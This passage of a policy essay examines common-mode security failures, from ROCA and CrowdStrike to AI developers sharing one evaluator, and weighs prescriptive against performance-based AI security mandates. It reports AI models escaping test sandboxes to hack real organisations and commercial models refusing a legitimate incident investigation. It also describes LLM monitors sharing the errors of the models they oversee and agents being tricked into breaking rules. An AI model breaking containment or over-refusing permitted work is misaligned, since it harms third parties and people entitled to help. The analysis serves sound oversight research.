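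Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it. The experiment does have limits. Most of the programmers had less than a year's work experience outside their degrees, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. All 27 programmers also worked on the same problem, so the degree of overlap might differ elsewhere. Knight and Leveson acknowledged this and concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that they are useless.

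The experiment was about accidental software errors, not deliberate break-ins, but it shows that separating teams isn't enough to keep them from making the same mistakes. Five security teams that struggle with the same passage in a standard may well leave the same gap in their defenses, even if they never talk to each other and buy different products.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

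Two NASA researchers had already proposed an explanation. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, started from the idea that some inputs are harder to handle than others. For each input *x*, they defined θ(*x*) as the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. The average of θ over all inputs is the probability *p* that one randomly chosen program fails. Two separately written programs both fail on a given input with probability θ(*x*)², so the overall probability that both fail is the average of θ², which equals

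*p*² + σ²

Here σ², the variance of θ, measures how much the difficulty differs from one input to another. Independence would give *p*² alone. The two results agree only if σ² is zero, meaning every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

They illustrated the point with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Somebody picks the condition at random before tossing both. Each coin lands tails half the time, so if the results were independent, both would land tails in 25% of trials. The actual figure is 26%, the average of 0.4² and 0.6², even though neither coin affects the other.

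The gap can be much larger in security. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of attack, and companies fail to stop 10% of attacks on average. If each kind succeeds against 10% of companies, two companies picked at random both fail in 1% of attacks. If eight kinds never succeed and the other two succeed against half of all companies, the average failure rate is still 10%, but both companies fail in 5% of attacks. An attacker who knows which two kinds work will use only those, and will defeat both companies 25% of the time.

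Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how much extra redundancy such overlap would require. In one example, each program failed on average twice in 10,000 runs, and the designers wanted a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion. If the versions failed independently, five would be enough. With the uneven difficulty that the researchers thought plausible, seventeen were needed. They invented that pattern of difficulty because nobody had measured one, so the result shows how large the error from assuming independence could be and is not an estimate for any real system.

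Running the same tests on different programs makes each one more reliable by exposing faults, but it may also make the programs more alike in the faults that remain. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyses this trade-off mathematically. For AI security, this means a shared audit could make every developer safer and still increase the proportion of successful attacks that work against all of them.

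According to The Shape of Code, cheap AI-written code has revived interest in N-version programming because the cost of writing several versions used to be the main obstacle. A developer could ask a language model for five versions of an access-control program. But if one model wrote all five, its misunderstandings could appear in every version, much as the students' did. Using models from different companies might reduce the overlap, but someone would have to measure whether it does.

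It is hard to measure how often failures coincide even in ordinary software. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independent failures when the required failure rate is extremely low. Knight and Leveson could run a million tests on 27 programs, but a regulator would have perhaps five or six developers and, hopefully, very few thefts to study. It could not learn from experience how often the developers' defences would fail together.

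### The argument over software monocultures

The best-known case for variety in computer security is a report on Microsoft, *CyberInsecurity*, in which Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that most of the world's computers ran Windows and so shared its flaws. They feared that a single attack could disrupt critical infrastructure, and wrote that the goal "must be to break the monoculture" (quoted in *The Cost of Principle*, 2003). "Monoculture" is a comparison with farming, where a disease that kills one plant in a field of identical crops can kill them all. In a follow-up essay, *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, Geer (2003) added that a monoculture needs ever more inputs to keep it going, such as energy and fertiliser on a farm.

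The report also warned that Microsoft could use the security threat as a reason to tie customers more closely to its products. A developer or vendor could similarly use a security standard to secure its own market. The critics had interests too, since their publisher, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, was a trade group in dispute with Microsoft over competition law. According to EDRi, a European digital rights group, the security company @stake dismissed its employee Daniel Geer, the report's lead author, and said that he had not obtained its approval to publish.

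Others doubted that variety was achievable. Bradner (2004) accepted that an organisation using ten unrelated operating systems would expose only about a tenth of its machines to any one attack. But he thought it would be nearly impossible to find more than three such systems, so he called the warnings "accurate but irrelevant". AI developers also have few alternatives, because they buy most of their specialised chips and much of their cloud computing from a handful of suppliers.

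Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the Microsoft report, later pointed out several weaknesses in its argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security, 2010). He argues that one operating system set up by experts is far more secure than two set up by people who know less. He also argues that two varieties are little better than one, since biological diversity comes from hundreds of varieties or millions of genomes. A second system can even make a connected network less secure, because an intruder only has to break into the weaker of the two.

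Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, gave the fullest reply (Schneider and Schneier are different people). The US Air Force planned to give all its new desktop computers almost identical software, and in October 2007 it convened experts to consider the risk. The resulting report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), divides attacks into three classes, and uniformity affects each class differently.

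| Attack | What the attacker exploits | Effect of uniformity | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration attack | A mistake in how someone set up the system | Helps, because experts can prepare one setup carefully | A contractor's account that still works after the contract ends |
| Technology attack | An error in the software itself | Harms, because the same exploit works on every copy | A bug in the gateway that guards the weights |
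| Trust attack | The trust that one machine places in another | Helps, because a varied network offers more ways in | A hacked research computer that can log in to the weight store |

The experts advised the Air Force to go ahead because they believed that configuration errors caused most of the weaknesses of their day. A uniform network is also easier to manage and repair, since one tested patch fits every machine. The belief about configuration errors was important to their conclusion, but the report admits that they had seen no data to confirm it. The report also predicts that once attackers can no longer exploit careless setups, they will turn to flaws in the shared software.

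To deal with those flaws, the experts proposed automated diversity, in which each computer randomly changes its own copy of a program without altering what the program does. Windows Vista, for example, placed parts of the operating system at different memory addresses on each machine. An exploit that relies on a fixed address will then usually crash the program instead of taking control of it. Birman and Schneider (2009) concluded in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a sensible defence.

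A crash can be disastrous for an air force in combat, but an AI developer would much rather lose its service for an hour than lose its weights. Automated diversity therefore suits the protection of weights well, at least against errors in a common product, but it can't correct a faulty rule or assumption. If a standard fails to count backups as copies, rearranging the memory of the approval software won't fix the omission. The Air Force report makes a similar point about attacks on what a shared interface permits by design. It warns that "Standards are a form of monoculture", because a successful standard spreads widely and attackers therefore gain more by studying it.

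Much of the disagreement comes from considering different groups of computers. Geer and colleagues considered the whole economy, while the Air Force was equipping one organisation whose machines trusted each other. A frontier developer resembles the Air Force internally, so it will often gain from using one carefully prepared setup throughout. That argument is much weaker between developers, whose networks are mostly separate, so the case for variety is stronger there. An unusual product at Anthropic gives an intruder no way into OpenAI unless the two companies are connected, for example through a supplier.

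### When is uniformity harmful?

Uniformity may be worthwhile even between companies if it makes every company much safer. Suppose five developers protect themselves in different ways, and each independently has a 20% chance of a breach in a given period. The chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and the chance that all five are breached is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

Now suppose a common standard cuts each developer's probability of a breach to 0.05 but means that either all five are breached or none is. The chance of at least one breach and the chance of five are then both 5%. The table also shows an ideal case in which the developers reach the same 0.05 by unrelated methods.

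| Number of developers breached | Different methods, 20% risk each | Common standard, 5% risk, fully shared | Different methods, 5% risk each |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 67% | 5% | 23% |
| At least 2 | 26% | 5% | 2.3% |
| At least 3 | 5.8% | 5% | 0.1% |
| At least 4 | 0.7% | 5% | 0.003% |
| All 5 | 0.03% | 5% | 0.00003% |

Which row matters depends on how the harm occurs. If one stolen model is enough to let a criminal group attack hospitals and banks, the first row matters, and the common standard is far better than the weaker, varied defences. Model theft is often like this, since a second stolen model may add little danger. But the developers' models differ in capability, so some thefts would do more harm than others.

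The bottom row matters when society needs some developers to remain secure. If saboteurs planted hidden behaviour in one company's model, hospitals and software firms could switch to another company's model, as long as the saboteurs had not reached it too. The same applies if power companies and banks come to rely on frontier models to find and repair flaws in their own software. On this measure, the common standard is about 150 times worse than the weaker, varied defences. It would have to cut the risk of the shared breach to about one in 3,000 to match them.

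In the last two columns, each developer faces the same 5% risk, but the chance of at least one breach is lower when failures are shared, because there is only one chance of a failure per period instead of five. The average number of breaches is one-quarter per period in both columns, but when failures are shared, all five developers are breached at once.

Full sharing is an extreme assumption. If the beta-factor model applied and only a tenth of each developer's 5% risk were shared, the chance of at least one breach would be about 21%. The chance that all five developers would be breached would be about 0.5%, which is still roughly sixteen times as high as under the weaker, independent defences. A regulator that mainly fears a breach of every developer at once should therefore worry about modest overlaps, such as a common login supplier.

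The weakest part of the example is the assumption that the risk falls from 20% to 5%. Nobody knows whether a real standard would reduce it that much, and the extra attention the standard attracts from attackers could undo part of the gain. If the shared risk rose back to 20%, the chance of at least one breach would still be lower than the original 67%, but the chance of losing all five would be more than 600 times the original.

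The breaches in the example also happen simultaneously, although in practice an attacker may need days or months to move from one company to the next. If the first victim notices quickly and warns the others, using the same product becomes an advantage, since one patch protects them all. But data theft is often hard to notice because the thief copies the data without removing it.

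## What happened when shared security practices failed?

Several well-documented failures in computer security spread because many organisations relied on the same chip, rule or product. In 2026 something similar happened to four AI developers that relied on the same outside tester. A mandate helped cause this shared reliance in some of these cases but not in others.

### A certified chip: the ROCA flaw

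In October 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic announced that security chips from the German company Infineon had been producing weak encryption keys. Manufacturers had built the chips into identity cards, login tokens and computers. *ROCA*, the notice from the researchers' group, CRoCS, dates the flaw in certified devices to 2012 or earlier.

The keys used RSA, a method that relies on two large secret prime numbers. The public key contains their product, and the method is safe as long as nobody can work backwards from the product to the primes. To save time, Infineon's software built each prime *p* with a shortcut:

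*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*)

Here *k* and *a* are random numbers, "mod *M*" means the remainder after division by *M*, and *M* is a fixed number, the product of many small primes. The problem appears even if *M* is only 30, or 2 × 3 × 5. Any prime above 5 leaves a remainder of 1, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 or 29 when divided by 30, but the shortcut can produce only primes that leave 1, 17, 19 or 23. With the real *M*, which had hundreds of digits, the shortcut excluded nearly all possible primes, and an attacker could find the right ones with a feasible amount of computing. The product of two such primes also shows the pattern, so anyone could recognise a weak key from its public half.

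Bernstein and Lange (2017), in *Reconstructing ROCA*, quote the discoverers' estimate that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take one processor core less than 100 years at worst and half as long on average, though many processors can share the work. They also reconstructed the attack from the first, limited announcement, so withholding the details gave the owners of weak keys little extra time.

About 750,000 Estonian identity cards contained the chip, in a country of 1.3 million people who use the cards to sign contracts and vote online. An attacker would have had to repeat the calculation for every card, so nobody could have forged the whole country's signatures, but forging one valuable signature would have cost tens of thousands of dollars at most. Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017 and issued new certificates. Officials had found no sign of identity theft, according to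 anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). The cards could also use elliptic-curve keys, which the flaw did not affect, so most holders could switch to those without getting a new card.

The chip had passed Common Criteria, an international scheme in which a laboratory examines a product and a government body certifies it. *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), a commentary by the security company RSA, notes that the chip held level 5+ on a scale that runs to 7. A higher level means that the laboratory checked the manufacturer's claims more thoroughly, not that the product is stronger. Infineon said that Germany's cybersecurity agency had certified the shortcut along with the rest of the software and that nobody had noticed a mathematical weakness. The faulty keys encrypted and signed correctly, so testing those functions would not have revealed the problem.

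The researchers found the flaw by comparing keys from many products. In an earlier study they had generated more than 60 million keys with 38 software libraries and smart cards, and Infineon's stood out. They blamed the long delay on the secrecy of the design, which kept outside experts from examining the shortcut. A recent case had a better outcome. *AI Governance Is Repeating Cybersecurity's Mistakes* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found a serious weakness in HAWK, a signature method that NIST was considering as a standard, after about 60 hours. HAWK's design was public, and its developers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had to use it.

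The law encouraged the use of a shared chip in Estonia's case. EU rules treat an electronic signature as equal to a handwritten one only if a certified device makes it, so the state had to buy a certified chip. No rule required the chip to come from Infineon, but the Estonian government chose a single card supplier for the whole country, so every new card had the same flaw.

### A recommended practice: forced password changes

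For decades, security officials told organisations to make their staff change passwords every few months. In 1985 the US agency that later became NIST set a maximum lifetime of one year in a federal standard. A Defense Department guideline of the same year gave the reasoning as a formula:

*P* = *L* × *R* / *S*

*P* is the probability that an attacker guesses a password during its lifetime, *L* is that lifetime, *R* is the number of guesses per day and *S* is the number of possible passwords. Halving the lifetime halves *P*.

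The formula overstates the benefit of changing passwords, because an attacker can keep guessing after each change. An attacker who can try 36% of all possible passwords in a year has a 36% chance of finding one that never changes. If the password changes every three months, the chance is 9% in each quarter, but the chance of at least one success in the year is still about 31% (1 − 0.91⁴). Sonia Chiasson and Paul van Oorschot made this argument in general form in *Quantifying the Security Advantage of Password Expiration Policies* (2015) and called the benefit minor at best.

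The calculation also assumes that people choose each new password at random. Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter tested this in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), using the password histories of more than 7,700 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which had required a change every three months. Many users had changed only a digit or a symbol. Starting from an old password, the researchers could guess a later one within five attempts for 17% of the accounts. With a stolen password file, a computer could find the later password in about three seconds for 41% of the accounts.

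In 2017, NIST advised against routine password changes and told organisations to force a change only when they had evidence that a password had been stolen. In 2025, it prohibited routine changes for systems that follow its guidelines. Bill Burr, who wrote NIST's influential 2004 password advice, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he regretted much of it and had had little real data to work with.

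Mandates were part of the reason so many organizations forced regular password changes. Federal agencies must follow NIST's catalogue of security controls, which required a maximum password lifetime until 2020, even though NIST had been advising against one in another publication for three years. The payment card industry's standard, which binds shops by contract, long required a change every 90 days. The 2022 version still allows this as one of two options where a password is the only protection. Many other companies adopted the practice without any legal duty, because auditors expected it and it was easy to check. Nobody has measured how many break-ins it caused, so the best evidence of harm is that it made passwords easier to predict.

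### A widely used product: CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update on 19 July 2024. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, which was less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was large because so many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

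CrowdStrike's own analysis, published that August, traced the crash to an update that required 21 pieces of information when the program on each computer supplied only 20. As a result, the program tried to read memory it shouldn't have. The automatic check before release also had an error and let the file through, and the company then sent it to everybody at once. Some customers had deliberately stayed one version behind to avoid this kind of problem, but that setting did not cover this type of file, so their machines crashed too.

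CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. A uniform fix was available almost immediately, but staff had to restart many machines by hand, and restoring 97% of them took about six days. Computers running other security products kept working. China escaped most of the disruption because its companies mainly use domestic software.

Compliance rules, which some commentators blamed, probably increased demand for the type of security software CrowdStrike sells, but the evidence that they favoured CrowdStrike itself is weak. Patrick McKenzie, a writer on financial infrastructure, argued in *Why the CrowdStrike Bug Hit Banks Hard* (2024) that American bank examiners expect software that monitors every computer, and that CrowdStrike was the choice a cautious bank could most easily defend. A 2021 presidential order also told federal agencies to adopt this type of software. But neither the examiners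 nor the order named a supplier, and Microsoft sold more of this software than CrowdStrike did. Large companies also had a good reason to buy it regardless of regulation, because criminals were attacking them. No study has yet compared how often regulated and unregulated companies of similar size bought CrowdStrike, which would be needed to settle the question.

Microsoft pointed to a different rule, its 2009 promise to the European Commission that rival security companies would get the same access to Windows as its own security products. That access reaches the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole machine. But Microsoft could have closed the core and still kept its promise by moving its own security products out too. If the rule did contribute, a measure meant to keep several suppliers in the market made one supplier's mistake more damaging.

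### One evaluator for four AI developers

To test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks, AI developers have them try to break into a simulated network. They hire specialist companies to run some of these tests. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that models had reached real computers outside the simulation. The companies' statements show that some of these tests had the same evaluator and the same error, while others did not.

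| Developer | Who ran or built the test | Why the model could reach the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (four incidents, January 2026 onwards) | Irregular | A configuration error |
| OpenAI | Irregular | A configuration error |
| Meta | Irregular | A configuration error |
| Google (May 2026) | Irregular | Improper access; Irregular calls it the same problem |
| OpenAI (the Hugging Face attack, July 2026) | OpenAI | The models exploited an unknown flaw |
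| OpenAI and Anthropic (July 2026) | The UK's AI Security Institute | The institute allowed it on purpose |

Irregular is an Israeli start-up with about 45 employees and roughly $80 million from investors, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs. It found six runs in which Claude had reached the internet from or through Irregular's environment and broken into real systems, at three organisations in all. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Claude did have access and neither company knew. Anthropic accepted that either company could have caught the mistake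 by checking the connections before the tests or by watching the logs.

In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company had overlooked a set of test sessions in its first search, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Anthropic confirmed in a later assessment that the same partner had built all four tests.

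OpenAI (2026) disclosed its own incident involving Irregular on 4 August, and Meta disclosed one the next day. *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson who called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular would not say that week whether other clients were affected. Google confirmed its case only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Irregular had told all the affected developers in late July, and that Google said it had seen no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked.

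The statements conflict on how much the tests had in common. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the disclosures to a single test scenario, in which a made-up company's name happened to match a real web address. OpenAI described the same coincidence, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports it for one of Google's three breaches. But Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents came from a different scenario, and the matching name explains only one of them. They share an open internet connection. Irregular sells its skill at running such tests, so it has an interest in presenting the incidents as one mistake, and Anthropic's account is more detailed. Meta did not say in its statement which scenario its model was working on.

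The shared fault also concentrated the damage. Irregular says that models from several of its customers targeted the same real address, so more than one developer's model apparently broke into the same small organisation, which had weak security.

The error went unnoticed for months. Irregular says this was because the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a long run, and its logs were already full of activity that looked like an attack. None of its clients found the problem through routine checks either, although each had its own staff and reasons to worry. They all seem to have assumed that the test environment was sealed. The AI Security Institute, which ran its tests separately, noticed unusual data transfers three days after its evaluation began and contained the activity within about an hour. Unlike the others, it knew that its agents were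 online.

Once Anthropic had found the fault, sharing a supplier sped up the response. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. With four separate evaluators, each developer might have had to find its own version of the mistake.

ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026) warns against treating the summer's events as one repeated failure. It contrasts the Hugging Face attack with the configuration errors and with a fourth developer, China's Moonshot AI, whose list of permitted connections was too broad. The warning is right for the group as a whole, but the article was published before Google's disclosure, and the failures in the tests at Irregular were common-mode in the strict sense, because one supplier's environment failed four competitors.

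No law made these developers hire Irregular. The EU Code of Practice asks signatories to use independent outside evaluators in many cases, which may have increased demand. But Meta never signed it, and none of the four has named it as the reason for hiring Irregular. The developers seem to have shared an evaluator because few companies can test frontier models. A law requiring outside testing could make more developers depend on the same few companies if it took effect before more evaluators existed. Ivezic notes that no public body registers or inspects such companies.

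The official response was advice from NIST, NSA and CISA, whose *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) include monitoring for unexpected activity and verifying containment before agents resume work. The AI Security Institute had adopted similar measures by October, when it resumed most of its evaluations after a pause, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These measures would probably have caught the open connection. Irregular is also preparing a paper on best practice, with planned help from OpenAI, so the company at the centre of the failure may shape the guidance its competitors follow.

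### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use language models to monitor other models and grade their work. This oversight is weaker than it looks if the monitor misses the monitored model's errors.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues measured how often more than 350 models made the same errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give about 33%. Models from the same company or with the same design made the same errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

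Simple agreement is a poor measure of this, because two good models will agree on most questions just by being right. Shashwat Goel, Joschka Strüber and colleagues corrected for it in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), with a score of the form

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × ⅓ of the questions, or about 81%. If they actually agree on 88%, then κ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for complete agreement, is about 0.36. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' capability. They also found that errors became more similar as models became more capable.

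Both studies rely mainly on exam-style questions, so a developer can't use them to estimate how often its monitor would miss a theft of weights. Evidence from deliberate attacks is more relevant. In a public competition run by Andy Zou, Maxwell Lin and colleagues, participants made 1.8 million attempts to trick 22 AI agents into breaking their rules (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025). More than 60,000 succeeded, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

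After an automatic first scan, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts of its models' behaviour for further incidents. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but several versions of Claude had mistaken real computers for simulated ones in the original tests, and a reviewer built similarly could make the same mistake when reading the transcripts. Anthropic has also brought in METR, whose staff can examine the transcripts themselves.

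Developers' safeguards can fail together too. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the intruder's commands. The models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Ivezic recounts that the company then used GLM 5.2, an openly available Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, to analyse about 17,600 actions in hours. Commercial providers had adopted similar restrictions for similar reasons, though no mandate required them to.

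### Software shared across AI companies

AI companies also reuse each other's code. In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported finding the same unsafe way of receiving data in several programs that run language models, including Meta's Llama Stack, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. Developers had copied code from one project to another, and one of SGLang's files credited vLLM. Oligo sells protection against such flaws, but Meta, Nvidia and the vLLM project confirmed the problem in their own security notices. An intruder who could reach an affected server might have been able to take it over.

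In July 2025, Nvidia disclosed another shared weakness, in a tool that lets separate customers' programs use the same AI chips. A malicious cloud customer could have bypassed the tool's isolation and reached other customers' data. Since most cloud companies offer Nvidia's chips, the flaw potentially affected many AI businesses at once.

Neither notice reported an attack, and the public record doesn't show which frontier developers ran the vulnerable versions near their model weights. The Hugging Face incident did involve damage. According to Ivezic, OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a commercial product from JFrog that many businesses use to store software. Any other developer that relied on Artifactory to isolate its tests would have had the same flaw, although no other has reported an escape through it. No security mandate required any of these products,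 and in all three cases they were shared because they were convenient and there were few suppliers to choose from.

### No known case from a government AI mandate

Nobody has publicly established that a government mandate on AI security caused several developers to fail in the same way. The mandates are recent, and those in force let developers choose most of their own controls. Proving such a case would require showing that developers adopted a control because the law required it and that the same flaw in that control caused security failures at more than one developer. Much of the evidence would be in confidential incident reports.

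The password rules are the nearest precedent because a public authority imposed them and they stayed in force for years after evidence against them emerged. Federal agencies, unlike private companies, could not simply drop the practice when the research changed. An AI mandate that specified controls in similar detail could likewise bind developers to practices that research no longer supports.

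## Should the law prescribe controls or results?

If the password rules had required federal agencies only to keep intruders out of accounts, each agency could have stopped forcing password changes as soon as research no longer supported the practice. Anyone drafting an AI security mandate must also decide how much of the method to write into law.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes rules by whether they govern a company's actions, results or planning. A prescriptive standard names the controls the company must install. A performance-based standard sets the required result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. A management-based standard requires the company to analyse its own risks, write a plan and follow it.

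According to Coglianese and Lazer, the best form of standard depends on how similar the companies are and how easily the regulator can measure results. If the companies are similar, one prescribed control can suit them all. If results are easy to measure, a performance-based standard lets each company choose how to achieve them. Management-based standards are most useful where companies differ and results are hard to measure. But they warn that such standards entangle government and industry far more than the other forms do, partly because nobody is sure what counts as "good management".

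Frontier AI security seems to suit management-based standards, because developers run different systems and a theft of weights is rare and may go unnoticed. This may be why California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both rely on plans that developers write themselves. The evidence that such rules work comes from other fields. In *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear found that factories subject to state rules of this kind cut their toxic releases more than other factories did. But in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash thought the gains too small and unreliable for such strategies to become the mainstay of environmental protection. Bennear could compare toxic releases because American factories have to report them, but nobody can count the thefts of weights that a security plan prevented.

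### One requirement in three forms

Suppose lawmakers want to stop a disloyal employee from stealing model weights. The table gives hypothetical wording for each form of standard and the likely effects.

| | Prescriptive | Performance-based | Management-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | "Two employees must approve every copy of the weights, including backups." | "No employee acting alone shall be able to remove a usable copy of the weights." | "The developer shall assess how an employee could steal the weights, write a plan to prevent it, follow the plan and revise it yearly." |
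| What the company must do | Install an approval system and record each approval | Find and close every route, by any means it likes | Study its own operations and choose its own controls |
| What an inspector can check | Whether the system refuses a copy with only one approval | Whether a tester with an employee's access can get the weights out | Whether the plan exists and staff follow it |
| Who gains influence | Whoever drafts the control, and companies that sell it | Whoever designs and runs the test | The developer, and the consultants and auditors who judge its plan |
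| How alike companies become | Very alike | Free to differ, but drawn towards whatever passes the test | Different at first, then drawn towards plans that auditors accept |

An inspector could check compliance with the prescriptive text in an afternoon. But that text does not cover an administrator who can switch the approval system off, and a company that has installed the system has no legal reason to look for such gaps. The performance-based text covers the administrator and every other way out, but failing to find one in testing does not prove that none exists.

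The management-based text makes the most use of what the company knows. Its engineers, unlike legislators, know where the backups go and which old accounts still work, so a conscientious company would probably find weaknesses that no outsider would have thought to mention. But a reluctant company could comply by writing an undemanding plan and following it. The minimum requirements in the FRONTIER Act would limit this, but they would also move the argument over prescribed controls into the rulemaking.

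### Do performance-based rules preserve variety?

Supporters of performance-based rules often argue that letting companies solve a problem in different ways would reduce the risk of common-mode failure. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) found that the arguments for such rules are mostly theoretical, because researchers have done little empirical work on them. There are good reasons to doubt the argument about variety in particular.

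A company that must achieve a result wants to know in advance whether the authorities will accept its method. A safe harbour gives it that certainty through a legal promise that a company which follows a stated practice will count as complying, or will have a defence if someone sues. The EU's presumption of conformity works this way. In the United States, a 2018 Ohio law gives companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to one of several named frameworks. This leaves companies a little choice, but the frameworks recommend many of the same controls.

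Auditors can narrow developers' choice of controls even if the law does not. Suppose an auditor has to decide whether "no employee acting alone" could steal the weights. If the first developer passes because it requires two approvals, the auditor will probably ask the next developer whether it does the same. Official guidance has a similar effect. An agency may offer two-person approval only as an example, but lawyers will advise their clients to copy it because following the regulator's own example is safe. Model documents also give companies a common starting point. METR's (2025) safety and security framework has sections on security mitigations, outside assessors and a healthy risk culture, all of which are subjects in the EU Code of Practice. Developers that used it as a template would produce similar plans.

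New Zealand's building rules show that a shared failure can spread through an industry even when the law prescribes results. The Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed instructions with required results, such as keeping water out of walls. Officials also published "acceptable solutions", and a builder who followed one automatically complied. In 1998 they accepted untreated pine for the frames of houses. Many builders combined it with smooth plaster cladding that trapped water, and the frames rotted. A 2009 study for the government estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected and that repairs would cost NZ$11.3 billion. Builders had been free to use other methods, but one approved material and one fashionable type of wall became widespread. Poor workmanship and weak inspection also contributed to the failures.

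A performance-based rule still has an advantage over a prescriptive one, because a developer with good reason to distrust the usual method can use another without waiting for an agency to amend the law. Fewer developers will do so if it is hard to prove that the alternative is as good.

### The EU Code of Practice as a mixture

The security terms of the EU Code combine all three forms. A developer that signs the Code must first set its own security goal, which has to cover insiders, non-state attackers and any other attackers the developer expects, given its models' current and probable future capabilities. Setting this goal is a management-based duty, and meeting it is a performance-based duty.

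An appendix then lists specific measures. For unreleased weights, these include a register of every device and location that holds a copy, alerts when someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device, and encryption at rest and in transit. Measures against insiders include background checks on people who could gain access to the weights. The list also includes sandboxes (sealed computing environments) to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out. Each measure serves a stated objective, and a developer may replace it with another that achieves the same objective. The duties do not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

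Allowing alternatives should slow the spread of a monoculture but is unlikely to stop it, because a developer that departs from the list has to show that its own measure works as well. The Code also mentions storing encryption keys in Trusted Platform Modules, a type of security chip. Infineon's were among the products with the ROCA flaw. If a similar flaw appeared in a popular chip today, a developer that stored its keys another way would be safer, but the Code gives developers little reason to do so, even though it permits it.

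Letting developers choose which attackers to defend against also means that two developers with equally capable models could both meet their security goals even though one is much better protected. One might plan only for criminals and disloyal staff, while the other also plans for a foreign intelligence service. The European Commission can object that the first developer should have planned for spies, but it would have to argue this case by case.

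### Why resistance to a capable attacker is hard to measure

A performance-based rule needs a reliable measure of the result. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead's *Performance-Based Regulation* distinguishes loosely specified standards from tight ones. The AI Act's requirement of "adequate" cybersecurity is loose. A rule requiring a company to keep a test team from stealing the model weights for 30 days would be tight, and so easier to enforce, but the company could prepare for the test and neglect everything outside it.

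Regulators tested Volkswagen's diesel cars in a laboratory, and the company's software detected the test and reduced emissions while it lasted. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) concludes that a rule prescribing results works only as well as the regulator can monitor them. An AI developer that knew the dates of a security test could similarly assign extra staff to monitor alarms only while the test lasted. The Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, advises agencies to consider large penalties where companies are likely to cheat or evade the rule.

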